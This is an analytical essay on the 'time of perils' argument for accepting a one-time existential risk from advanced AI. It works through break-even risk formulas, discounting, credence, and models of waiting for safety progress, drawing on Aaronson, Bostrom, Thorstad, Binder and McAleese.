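# The time-of-perils argument for accepting a higher risk from advanced AI

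## What the argument claims

The time-of-perils argument is a case for accepting a sizeable one-time risk of human extinction in order to build advanced artificial intelligence. Its proponents believe that humanity is already in danger from nuclear war, engineered diseases and other products of its own technology, and that the danger will last until something ends it. They think advanced AI could end it. If they are right, humanity might be more likely to survive by building it than by refusing to. The argument comes up when people have to decide how much risk from AI to tolerate, because they can use it to calculate a limit from their beliefs about other dangers.

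The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Aaronson admitted that his own Faust parameter might be as high as 2%.

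Taken literally, Aaronson accepts the 2% risk in exchange for knowledge, such as the true theory of quantum gravity and an explanation of consciousness. Later in the same post, he separately hopes that AI might also help with climate change, war and the weakness of liberal democracy, but admits he doesn't know whether it can. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) combines the two points, saying that Aaronson accepts the 2% because so much else threatens to wipe humanity out and AI might save it. This summarizes the post loosely but describes the time-of-perils argument well.

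It also fits what Aaronson wrote the following month in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He put the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and gave a similar probability, maybe a higher one, that it would play a central part in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%. He favoured going ahead, with extreme caution. The 2% here is a forecast, whereas in February it was the risk he would tolerate. Because the two probabilities are roughly equal, they give no reason to proceed without estimates of how large the other dangers are, how much of them AI would remove, and whether humanity could be saved from them with less risk.

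### From Sagan to Ord

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined that on many worlds life might form, intelligence evolve, and technology then give a civilization the power to destroy itself. Some civilizations set limits on what anyone may do and make it through, while others perish. Sagan listed when humanity had acquired or noticed dangers of its own making (nuclear weapons in 1945, the threat to the ozone layer in 1974, plans to move asteroids in the 1980s) and inferred that more were probably on the way. He proposed space settlement as the lasting way out, since a species living on many worlds could survive the loss of one.

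The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar claim without using Sagan's phrase. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history" and predicted that if humanity acts wisely over those centuries, it will survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. William MacAskill, who collected these remarks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, though Parfit's first remark came ten years before *Pale Blue Dot*. He also points out that Parfit gave no argument for the claim in his written work. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is probably false, in the sense that he doubts altruists can do more good with a given sum now than at any other time. One can agree with him and still think that the risk of extinction is unusually high.

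MacAskill refers readers to *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, for a detailed defence. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The time-of-perils hypothesis, which comes from this line of thought, is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which the risk stays very low in every later period. He expects humanity to reach it mainly through better institutions and norms, and through more patience and prudence than it has shown so far.

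"Very low" is a stricter standard than it sounds. *What is existential security?*, a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, reproduces Ord's arithmetic. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90%. The post adds that a constant risk could also meet the standard if it were small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year, for example, would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

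The time-of-perils idea does not itself require AI. The researcher Carl Shulman included AI as one of several ways out of the dangerous period in a 2022 list, which the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry quotes. He gives seven reasons to expect existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries. One is that aligned AI (roughly, AI that reliably pursues what people want from it) would block threats from misaligned AI and much else. Another is that AI police systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The others include wealth, cheap detection of pathogens, local manufacturing and space colonies. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, takes from Sagan's *Contact* the idea of a "technological adolescence" that a species must survive. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building these systems, treats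 AI as the hardest danger of this period, with a hugely better world on the other side of it. The argument depends on AI being both a peril and a way out.

### A yearly risk and a one-time risk

Nuclear weapons expose humanity to some chance of catastrophe every year that it keeps them. Writers on the subject call this a state risk, meaning a risk that comes from remaining in a vulnerable state and builds up with the time spent there. A transition risk comes from leaving that state, and humanity faces it only once.

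Three quantities follow, and the rest of the reasoning uses them throughout:

- background risk (*b*) is the yearly probability of existential catastrophe while nobody has deployed advanced AI;
- transition risk (*p*) is the one-time probability that building and deploying advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe;
- later risk (*a*) is the yearly probability of existential catastrophe after a successful deployment.

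A yearly risk can be compared with a one-time risk by working out how it accumulates over a period. If the background risk were 0.1% a year, a round number used only for illustration, it would accumulate to 2% in about twenty years, 9.5% in a century and 63% in a thousand years. A person willing to accept a 2% transition risk would then be taking on, all at once, about as much risk as humanity already faces every two decades.

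In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the trade with a patient who has advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death during the operation, but would give the patient many good years if it succeeds. Whether and when to operate depends on things like the patient's attitude to risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available.

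Bostrom compares building advanced AI to risky heart surgery, in response to writers who liken it to Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette avoids the danger, but a patient who declines surgery still has heart disease. Häggström's comparison is closer to Russian roulette. A taxi driver proposes to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. If the passengers refuse, they only arrive five minutes later. The comparisons differ on the factual question of what would happen to humanity if it decided not to build advanced AI.

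Sagan had already stated the surgical rule in *Pale Blue Dot*, while discussing someone else's estimate of how long humanity will last. People agree to an operation that 95% of patients survive only if the disease has more than a 5% chance of killing them. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing how deadly the disease is. In Bostrom's paper, much of the danger is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within several decades unless medicine changes radically. But humanity continues when individuals die, and nobody has established that it too has a fatal condition, as premise 1 below asserts. Bostrom mentions existential risk from other technologies, which he expects to rise, but his models take a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view, which also counts people who may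 exist in the future, requires separate figures.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Background risk is substantial and persists.** Without advanced AI, *b* is large enough to matter and stays that way. Testing this takes an estimate of the danger humanity faces without advanced AI, and then a check on whether the dangerous period would end anyway.
2. **Successful AI makes later risk very small.** After a good outcome, *a* is close to zero and remains there. The test is a judgement about what advanced AI could do against each kind of danger, and for how long.
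3. **Humanity takes the AI risk once.** The test comes when regulators try to turn one total for all of humanity into limits for particular AI systems.
4. **No better route exists.** Neither waiting for safer AI nor reaching safety by some other path would do as well. Recalculating the permitted risk with waiting allowed tests the first half; the check on whether the perils would end without AI tests the second.
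5. **The gain outweighs the risk.** This means that *p* is below the break-even risk (*p\**), the transition risk at which deploying AI now and the stated alternative have equal expected value. Testing it means calculating *p\**, starting with the case where the alternative is never to build advanced AI, and then deciding whose lives count and who must agree.

From these it follows that humanity does better to deploy advanced AI than to hold back.

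The time-of-perils hypothesis alone does not establish premises 1 and 4, and its older forms count against them. Sagan, Parfit and Ord all thought humanity could leave the dangerous period without help from AI, and Shulman agrees on five of his seven grounds. Anyone who shares this view should expect *b* to fall eventually without AI, which limits the gain from AI to avoiding the danger humanity would face in the meantime. The argument needs a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which AI can end the perils and they would otherwise end much later or never.

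Premise 3 is more questionable than it looks. Häggström warns that a developer who accepts a 2% risk for one model will presumably accept it for the next, and so will every competitor. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. Bostrom concedes that AI may arrive through a long series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, but he treats the single launch as a simplification that should carry over to messier cases. It does carry over if *p* covers the whole series, but not if each company treats *p* as its own allowance.

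Amodei would defend premise 4 on different grounds. He considers it untenable to stop AI or even to slow it substantially, because if one company or country held back, others would carry on. If so, there is no better route because there is no alternative to building AI. But then never building it isn't an option either, and an argument for choosing to build over never building loses most of its use. The remaining choice is about timing, where Amodei sees some room because denying advanced chips to authoritarian states could give democracies a few years to build more carefully.

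### The hypothesis in its original use

The people who developed the hypothesis used it to argue for the opposite conclusion, that reducing existential risk deserves great sacrifices. If a long and safe future lies just beyond the present danger, then surviving that danger is worth an enormous amount. Parfit concluded, in a line that MacAskill quotes, that "what now matters most is that we avoid ending human history."

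*High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines how much that conclusion depends on the hypothesis. Suppose every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is *fv*, whatever the level of risk. A 10% cut is therefore worth a tenth of a century. The gain is so small because the people saved face the same risk in the next century.

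A time of perils can change the result greatly. If the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, the same 10% cut is worth about 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01%, the cut is worth about 160. If the perils last fifty centuries, the value falls back to about a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly not survive to reach the safe period. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported, but his doubts concern other ways the perils might end. He says in a footnote that he will not address the possibility that AI ends them, so he neither refutes nor defends the AI version.

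The old and new uses are compatible, because a safe future makes it valuable to reduce *p* as well as the risk of nuclear war. Someone who accepts the hypothesis therefore has a reason to want advanced AI eventually and a reason to spend heavily on making it safer first. Which reason should take priority at a given time depends on how much background risk accumulates during a delay and on the rate of safety progress (*s*), the continuous yearly rate at which safety work lowers transition risk during that delay.

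### Why the argument needs a number

Häggström, a critic of the AI companies, argues that some nonzero risk of extinction must be acceptable. Crossing a street has some chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he would not object to an AI model whose chance of ending civilization was 10⁻³⁰. A one-in-a-million risk would mean 8,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive, but he does not rely on multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses, a method that decision theorists still dispute. He does not name a limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

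The omission is hard to sustain in guaranteed-safe AI, a technical programme in which a verifier must prove, relative to a model of the world, that an AI system meets a safety specification. The specification is a formal statement of what the system must not do. For harms that nobody can rule out entirely, it has to include a maximum probability of harm, usually over a stated period. Somebody has to choose that maximum before the verifier can show that a system stays under it.

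## Calculating the permitted risk if the alternative is never to build advanced AI

Suppose humanity must either deploy advanced AI now or never build it. This comparison is favourable to the time-of-perils argument, because being able to wait for safer AI usually lowers the risk worth taking. The permitted risk is also easiest to calculate in this case.

The calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that every year humanity survives has the same value and that an existential catastrophe ends all value, so a permanent collapse counts the same as extinction. It also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant forever, at *b* without AI and *a* after a successful deployment.

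### From two yearly risks to one permitted risk

If humanity never builds advanced AI and faces a constant extinction risk of *b* per year, its chance of surviving to year *t* is e^(−*bt*). Adding up that chance over all future years gives an expected future of 1/*b* years. If *b* is 0.1% a year, that is 1,000 years.

A successful deployment would give humanity 1/*a* years on average. But deployment succeeds only with probability 1 − *p*, and a failure leaves no future to count, so the expected future with AI is (1 − *p*)/*a* years. The break-even risk is the value of *p* that makes the two futures equally long:

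(1 − *p\**)/*a* = 1/*b*, and therefore *p\** = 1 − *a*/*b*.

Suppose successful AI would cut the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.001%. Humanity could then expect to last 100,000 years instead of 1,000. The break-even transition risk is 99%, because a 1% chance of 100,000 years also gives an expected 1,000 years. At a transition risk of 98%, deployment is better by this formula even though catastrophe is almost certain, since the expected future doubles to 2,000 years. Bostrom's figure of 97% comes from a similar comparison that counts only people already alive.

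Under the formula, the permitted risk equals the proportion by which successful AI would lower the yearly risk. If AI would halve the yearly risk, the permitted risk is 50%, and if AI would remove nine tenths of it, the permitted risk is 90%. Any danger that AI cannot remove therefore limits the permitted risk. For example, if a third of the background risk would remain after AI succeeds, the permitted risk cannot exceed two thirds.

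Remaining dangers have a similar effect on other such calculations. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reworked Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of saving a year of human life by reducing biological risk. In one of their models, the cost was between about 13 cents and $5. When Thorstad allowed for a total existential risk of 20% per century, it rose to between $50 and $200, because humanity could escape an engineered disease and still soon be destroyed by something else.

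At the break-even risk, building advanced AI is exactly as good as never building it, so a risk just below that level makes building it only slightly better. In the example, each percentage point of transition risk removes 1,000 expected years, as much as the whole expected future without AI. Anyone who accepts the figures should therefore put great effort into reducing the risk from 20% to 19%, even though both are far below the break-even risk.

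The break-even risk can be even higher in a world that is already nearly safe. If the background risk is one in a million a year, humanity can expect to last another million years, more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. If successful AI would lower that risk to one in a billion a year, the break-even risk is 99.9%, higher than in the earlier world that was a thousand times more dangerous. The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is how many times safer successful AI would make humanity. It therefore doesn't depend on premise 1, which asserts that humanity is in serious danger.

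### Thorstad's model of a time of perils

Constant background risk is a crude picture of a time of perils, which by definition is supposed to end. The model in *High risk, low reward* lets it end. Humanity faces a risk *r* in each of *N* perilous centuries and a much lower risk *q* in every century after that. Each century has value *v*. The safe future, for those who reach it, is worth *S* = *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and leaves all later risks alone, is then worth

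*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*.

The part before the plus sign is the extra value that humanity can expect during the perils, which is small because it never exceeds *fv*. The part after it is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*, but humanity must then survive the other *N* − 1 perilous centuries, and its chance of surviving each one is 1 − *r*.

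With a risk of 20% in each perilous century, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk (from 20% to 18%) has the following value, in centuries' worth of human existence at today's value:

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

All fifteen entries follow from the formula. The paper's prose mistakenly gives 160 centuries instead of 16 for two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%.

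Thorstad draws two conditions from the model, that the perilous period must be short and that the later risk must be very low. He illustrates the first by comparing a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance every day for a year. The first person should put great effort into surviving the weekend, because a long life probably follows, but the second will almost certainly die within the year and might as well enjoy the time left. The later risk matters because it determines the value of the safe future. By the method in *Three mistakes*, even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years requires a risk below two in a million per century, which is about a hundred thousand times lower than the 20% in the table.

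The case for building AI needs a very low later risk for the same reason, but it does not need the perils to be short. Cutting this century's risk is worth little unless something else soon ends the danger. Building AI is worth most when the danger would otherwise last a long time, because AI is what ends it. The table therefore does not directly give the permitted risks.

Another model in the same paper is closer to what advanced AI would have to do. It calculates the value of an action that lowers the risk by the same fraction in every century, for all time. If the risk is 20% per century, a 10% cut is worth only five ninths of a century, and a 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could lower the risk for that long, and asks whether institutions founded now, or their descendants, would still exist in millions of years. A proponent of the AI argument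 has to claim that advanced AI or its descendants would.

All these models hold the risks constant within each period. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends them to more complicated patterns of risk, effects that persist for varying lengths of time, and more kinds of growth in value. These refinements change the calculations considerably. But the criticism that the argument can justify almost any limit does not depend on them, because it already applies to the simplest version.

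### How the same argument yields almost any limit

**The horizon.** Most of the 99% comes from the very distant future. Of the 100,000 years that humanity can expect after a success, about 90% lie more than 10,000 years ahead. Suppose a decision-maker cares only whether humanity is still alive in year *T*. The chance is e^(−*bT*) without AI and (1 − *p*)e^(−*aT*) with it, and the two are equal when

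*p\** = 1 − e^(−(*b* − *a*)*T*).

Someone could instead count the years that humanity lives through before year *T*, which gives lower figures because an early catastrophe then costs more than a late one. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a later risk near zero, the permitted risks are:

| Horizon | Counting survival to that year | Counting years lived before it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 5% |
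| 1,000 years | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 years | almost 100% | 90% |

Nothing about AI or the background danger changes from one row to the next. The decision-maker has only looked further ahead.

Discounting has the same effect, but more gradually. A discount rate acts like an extra yearly risk added to both futures, so at 2% a year the rates being compared become 2.001% and 2.1%, and the permitted risk drops from 99% to just under 5%. As *High risk, low reward* points out, economists commonly discount climate damage by several percent a year, while many philosophers see no good reason to value a benefit less merely because it comes later. Two regulators who agreed on every forecast could therefore set limits of 5% and 99% because they chose different discount rates.

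The permitted risk also depends on how long AI keeps humanity safe. If the annual risk stayed low for 1,000 years and then returned to 0.1%, the permitted risk would be about 50%, even for someone who counted every future year equally.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that successful AI would leave the yearly risk, *b*, unchanged and a 1% chance that it would cut that risk a thousandfold. The expected future after a successful deployment is then 0.99 × 1/*b* + 0.01 × 1,000/*b*, or 10.99/*b*. That is almost eleven times as long as the future without AI, so the permitted risk of catastrophe is 1 − 1/10.99, about 91%, even for someone who thinks the argument's central claim is very probably false.

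Expected value requires averaging the lengths of the possible futures, and the rare safe future is so long that it dominates the average. It is easy to average the later risk by mistake. The person's average estimate of that risk is about 99% of the background risk, and putting it into *p\** = 1 − *a*/*b* gives a limit of only 1%, which is far too low. Reporting only a single best estimate of the later risk hides the possibility of a long, safe future.

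The limit also depends on how much safety the believer imagines. The next table gives the permitted risk when the remaining credence goes to no change in risk at all:

| Credence in the fall | Hundredfold fall | Thousandfold fall | Millionfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |

A sceptic can bring the permitted risk almost to zero by moving down a column of the table, and a believer can restore it by moving to the right. No experiment will distinguish a thousandfold fall in risk from a millionfold one in time to be useful.

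Later years may be worth more than earlier ones, if more people are alive or their lives are better. This raises the permitted risk, because humanity is more likely to reach those later years if AI makes the future safer. If AI would halve the yearly risk, the permitted risk is 50% when every year has the same value, 75% when value rises in proportion to time, and 87.5% when it rises with the square of time. With the original hundredfold fall in yearly risk, the corresponding figures are 99%, 99.99% and 99.9999%.

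Growth at a fixed rate of just 0.001% a year would match the later risk in the example and make the successful future infinitely valuable, so the formula would permit any risk short of certainty. At 2% a year, both futures are infinitely valuable and the formula gives no answer. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 11,000 years. He is also wary of assuming growth in proportion to the cube of time, which could come from settling space in all directions, partly because leading population models now predict decline. These are good reasons to reject the most extreme inputs, but the 99% figure does not depend on those inputs.

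### How much of this is the fault of expected value

One defence of the time-of-perils argument is that expected-value reasoning always goes wrong when the stakes are enormous, so this argument is no worse than many others. The defence has some merit. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, a mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Pascal barely believes the promise, but a large enough reward makes up for any amount of doubt. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour constructs a version in which the mugger draws on research about existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. In the bottom row of the credence table, a millionfold gain in safety likewise makes up for a credence of one in 100,000.

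The permitted risk can be high even when the stakes are not astronomical. In Thorstad's model with a 20% risk per century, humanity can expect four more centuries, and a permanent 90% cut in risk would raise that to 49. Both figures are modest for this literature, yet accepting a one-time risk of about 90% to get that cut would still break even. This result depends on risk neutrality, under which a one-in-ten chance of 49 centuries is roughly as good as a near-certainty of five.

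A decision-maker could reject this neutrality and instead compare, for example, the median length of the two futures, meaning the length that humanity has an even chance of exceeding. Under that rule, the permitted risk in the original example falls from 99% to just under 50%, because at any higher risk humanity would more likely than not be lost at once. The median is a poor guide in other respects, since it ignores how bad the worse half of the outcomes is, and few people would call a 50% risk cautious. But changing the rule removes about half of the permitted risk even though the forecasts stay the same, so the choice of rule needs its own defence.

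Proponents of the time-of-perils argument say that refusing to build AI isn't safe because humanity is already at risk. The nearly safe world shows a fault in the argument itself, which is that the calculation doesn't depend on this present danger when every future year counts equally. It supports accepting the risk for people who could expect another million years as well as for people who could expect a thousand, and in the example the support is stronger for the first group. Present danger matters again only if the decision-maker sets a horizon or discounts the future. With a horizon of a century, the permitted risk is about 0.01% in the nearly safe world and roughly 10% in the dangerous one. A proponent who wants to rest the case on present danger should therefore adopt a horizon or a discount rate, and give up the 99% figure.

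### Whether a small chance of security is enough

Defenders of work on existential risk answer doubts about the time-of-perils hypothesis by saying that it need not be probable. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad, 2025) quotes two of them. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99% looks like, so critics who deny that the expected stakes are high must show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a numerical example. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ is worth 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

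In both passages, they were defending efforts to prevent extinction, not arguing for gambling on AI. But the credence demonstration uses the same reasoning, so a reply to one is relevant to the other.

Thorstad mainly answers that people can invent endless scenarios with small chances of enormous stakes. He proposes a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he could happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Because countless rival stories about the far future cannot all be true, most must have tiny probabilities. On this view, 1% is a substantial claim that needs evidence rather than a modest default.

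Thorstad then lists the claims that make up the strong form of the hypothesis: existential risk is 10–20% this century; within a few centuries, the risk per century will drop quickly, by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude; and it will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He doubts that all of these claims together deserve a probability anywhere near 1%, and does not think it obvious that they deserve even 10⁻⁵.

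Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that the 1% was an illustration, and that the logical point was that a critic cannot dismiss a high-stakes possibility merely by showing that it is unproven or unlikely. This complaint has some force against the earlier work. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, concluded that the hypothesis is "probably false", but a hypothesis that is probably false can still dominate an expected value. Yetter-Chappell also finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols. This seems right, if only because people want to survive and will work to make the world safer, whereas nobody is working towards the carols. But the time of perils could be more credible than a joke hypothesis and still have a probability below 1%, and anyone who uses that number to justify a limit on AI risk has to defend it.

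The result depends on how fast credence should fall as the claimed safety rises. If a future ten times safer is always more than ten times less likely, the extreme futures add little and the permitted risk stops rising, but if credence falls more slowly, those futures largely determine the result. Thorstad insists that stronger claims need stronger evidence, which supports the first pattern, but he does not show that credence falls quickly enough.

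Another response is to ignore tiny probabilities. Thorstad reports proposals to disregard chances below about one in 100,000 (Condorcet), one in a million (Borel) or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ (Bradley Monton). None of these thresholds would change the 91% result, because it relies on a credence of 1%.

Thorstad's strategy of "shedding zeroes" works better. He doesn't expect any single objection to defeat the case for prioritising the far future, but thinks that several might do so together, each removing a few factors of ten from its value. Small doubts barely lower the break-even risk, but larger ones eliminate it. In the original example, successful AI makes the expected future 100 times longer, and the break-even risk is 99%. Removing one factor of ten, perhaps because the safety may not last, lowers it to 90%, and removing another lowers it to zero. The case for work on the far future may be able to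 lose dozens of factors of ten, but an argument that relies on a hundredfold gain in safety fails after losing two.

The appeal to small chances has a further weakness when applied to building AI. Unlike money spent on preventing extinction, a failed deployment destroys humanity's other hopes, including any chance of becoming secure without AI. The calculation must count that chance too, however small. If successful AI has a 1% chance of reducing risk a thousandfold, and a world without AI has a 0.5% chance of achieving the same reduction by other means, the permitted risk is about 45%, compared with 91% if the world without AI has no such chance. If the two chances are equal, the permitted risk is zero. For large gains in safety, the rule is roughly *p\** = 1 − (chance of security without AI)/(chance of security after successful AI), so the permitted risk barely depends on the size of the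 imagined future.

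## Recalculating the permitted risk when waiting is possible

Humanity could wait to build advanced AI until safety researchers have made it less dangerous. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone rushes to build it, but they would also consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built it. If waiting is possible, the permitted risk depends on whether another year of safety work would remove more danger than the extra year would add.

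### Binder's model

Bostrom credits a "minimalist timing model" to Damon Binder, who published *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* in 2021. Binder assumes that humanity can build AGI whenever it likes. Humanity then achieves its full potential if the AGI is safe and dies out otherwise. The only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

During a delay, humanity's chance of surviving to year *t* is e^(−*bt*), as it is if nobody ever builds AI. Meanwhile safety work lowers the transition risk from its present level, *p*₀, to *p*₀e^(−*st*). The chance of reaching safety by deploying in year *t* is therefore

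e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*st*)).

Over a short delay, safety work adds to this chance at a rate of *sp* per year. Background danger reduces it at a rate of *b*(1 − *p*), because a catastrophe during the delay matters only if deployment would have succeeded. The two rates balance when *sp* = *b*(1 − *p*), which gives

*p\** = *b*/(*b* + *s*).

Humanity does better to wait until the transition risk has fallen to this level, and then deploy. The table uses a background risk of 0.1% a year and a later risk near zero. Its last two columns show what happens if the transition risk starts at 20%.

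| Yearly cut in transition risk | Permitted risk | Best delay | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 29 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 50% | none | 80% |
| none | almost 100% | none | 80% |

If safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year, waiting is better than deploying at once. Waiting 29 years exposes humanity to a background risk of almost 3% but lowers the transition risk from 20% to 0.9%. Someone who compared deployment only with never building AI would accept the 20% risk at once, because it is far below the 99% that this comparison permits.

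Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking. A few percent is low compared with the 99% that the argument permits when nobody can wait.

### How waiting changes the earlier results

Binder ignores the years that people live before deployment and assumes that later risk is zero. Without those simplifications, deploying at a transition risk of *p* gives humanity (1 − *p*)/*a* more years on average. Waiting another year adds the year itself. It also lowers the transition risk by about *sp*, which is worth *sp*/*a* years, and costs *b*(1 − *p*)/*a* years because a catastrophe might come first. The gains and the cost balance when *a* + *sp* = *b*(1 − *p*), so

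*p\** = (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *s*).

An appendix to Bostrom's paper contains an equivalent result that uses the ordinary death rates of people now alive instead of extinction risks. If safety work achieves nothing, *s* is zero and the formula becomes 1 − *a*/*b*, the earlier limit for when the alternative is never building AI. Otherwise, the permitted risk is this limit multiplied by *b*/(*b* + *s*).

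Even if successful AI made humanity perfectly safe for ever, *a* could only fall to zero, and the permitted risk would still be no higher than *b*/(*b* + *s*). This is because a better future increases the expected loss from both waiting and rushing. If the transition risk is 20% and the safe future would last 100,000 years, the background danger from waiting another year would take away about 80 expected years. A year of safety work that cut the transition risk by a tenth, to 18%, would add 2,000. If the safe future were ten times as long, waiting would lose 800 expected years and gain 20,000.

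A proponent who stresses how much humanity stands to gain from successful AI is also making a case for patience, since a larger gain means that each percentage point of avoidable risk puts more at stake. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper had shown that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

Several of the earlier results change drastically if humanity can wait while safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year:

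| Assumptions | Permitted risk if the alternative is never to build | Permitted risk if humanity can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 99% | 0.93% |
| The same, with future years discounted at 2% a year | 5% | 0.8% |
| A 1% chance of a thousandfold fall, otherwise no change | 91% | 0.85% |
| Yearly risk falls from one in a million to one in a billion | 99.9% | 0.0009% |

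When waiting is possible, the two regulators who would have set limits of 5% and 99% because of their discount rates almost agree. Someone who thinks AI would probably leave the background risk unchanged arrives at nearly the same limit as someone who is sure it would bring safety. The case for accepting a risk from AI is now by far the weakest in the nearly safe world, where it had been the strongest. Proponents wanted this last result when they appealed to present danger, although the limit they get is around 1%.

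The argument can still yield very different limits, but the disagreement is now mainly about *s*. Lowering the yearly cut from 10% to 0.1% raises the permitted risk from 0.9% to 50%.

### McAleese's comparison

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) made the same comparison less formally. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On Ord's figures, the dangers that build up year by year, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, added only about 0.003% a year. Each year of delay would therefore remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it added, and humanity could accept a delay of a thousand years if those were the only other dangers.

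New technologies were a greater worry. Again using Ord's figures, McAleese estimated about an 8% chance that engineered pandemics and other new technologies would cause an existential catastrophe this century. Spread evenly over the century, this is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, still well below the one point gained from research. But the risk may be uneven, because each danger could appear when somebody develops the technology. Humanity might then have to survive it without AI's help and still face the risk from AI afterwards. McAleese therefore suggested slowing the other dangerous technologies too, so that delaying AI wouldn't change the order in which the technologies arrived.

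The two models also differ in how safety work progresses. In Binder's, it removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, so each year removes less than the last. In McAleese's, it removes a fixed amount each year. If that amount is larger than the yearly background risk, humanity should keep waiting until no transition risk is left, which would take 50 years from a start of 50%. McAleese guessed this linear rate, and says that with diminishing returns another year of research would eventually add more risk than it removed. The limits of 0.9% and 9% in the first table therefore assume a particular kind of progress as well as a particular speed.

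### Why individual actors accept more risk

Binder points out that a government or company may face dangers of its own that do not threaten humanity as a whole. A government could lose a nuclear war that many people elsewhere survived. Suppose a government puts its yearly chance of destruction at 1%, while humanity's is 0.1%. If safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year, the government will want to deploy when that risk reaches about 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until it falls to 0.9%.

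Binder infers that publishing a safety technique could make a catastrophe more likely. If the technique cuts the transition risk from 12% to 7%, the government will deploy a system that it would otherwise have held back. This is a real worry, but publishing does harm only if something outside the model, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government while it waited. In the model, the government without the technique would have waited about three years and then deployed at a 9% risk, which is worse than deploying at 7%.

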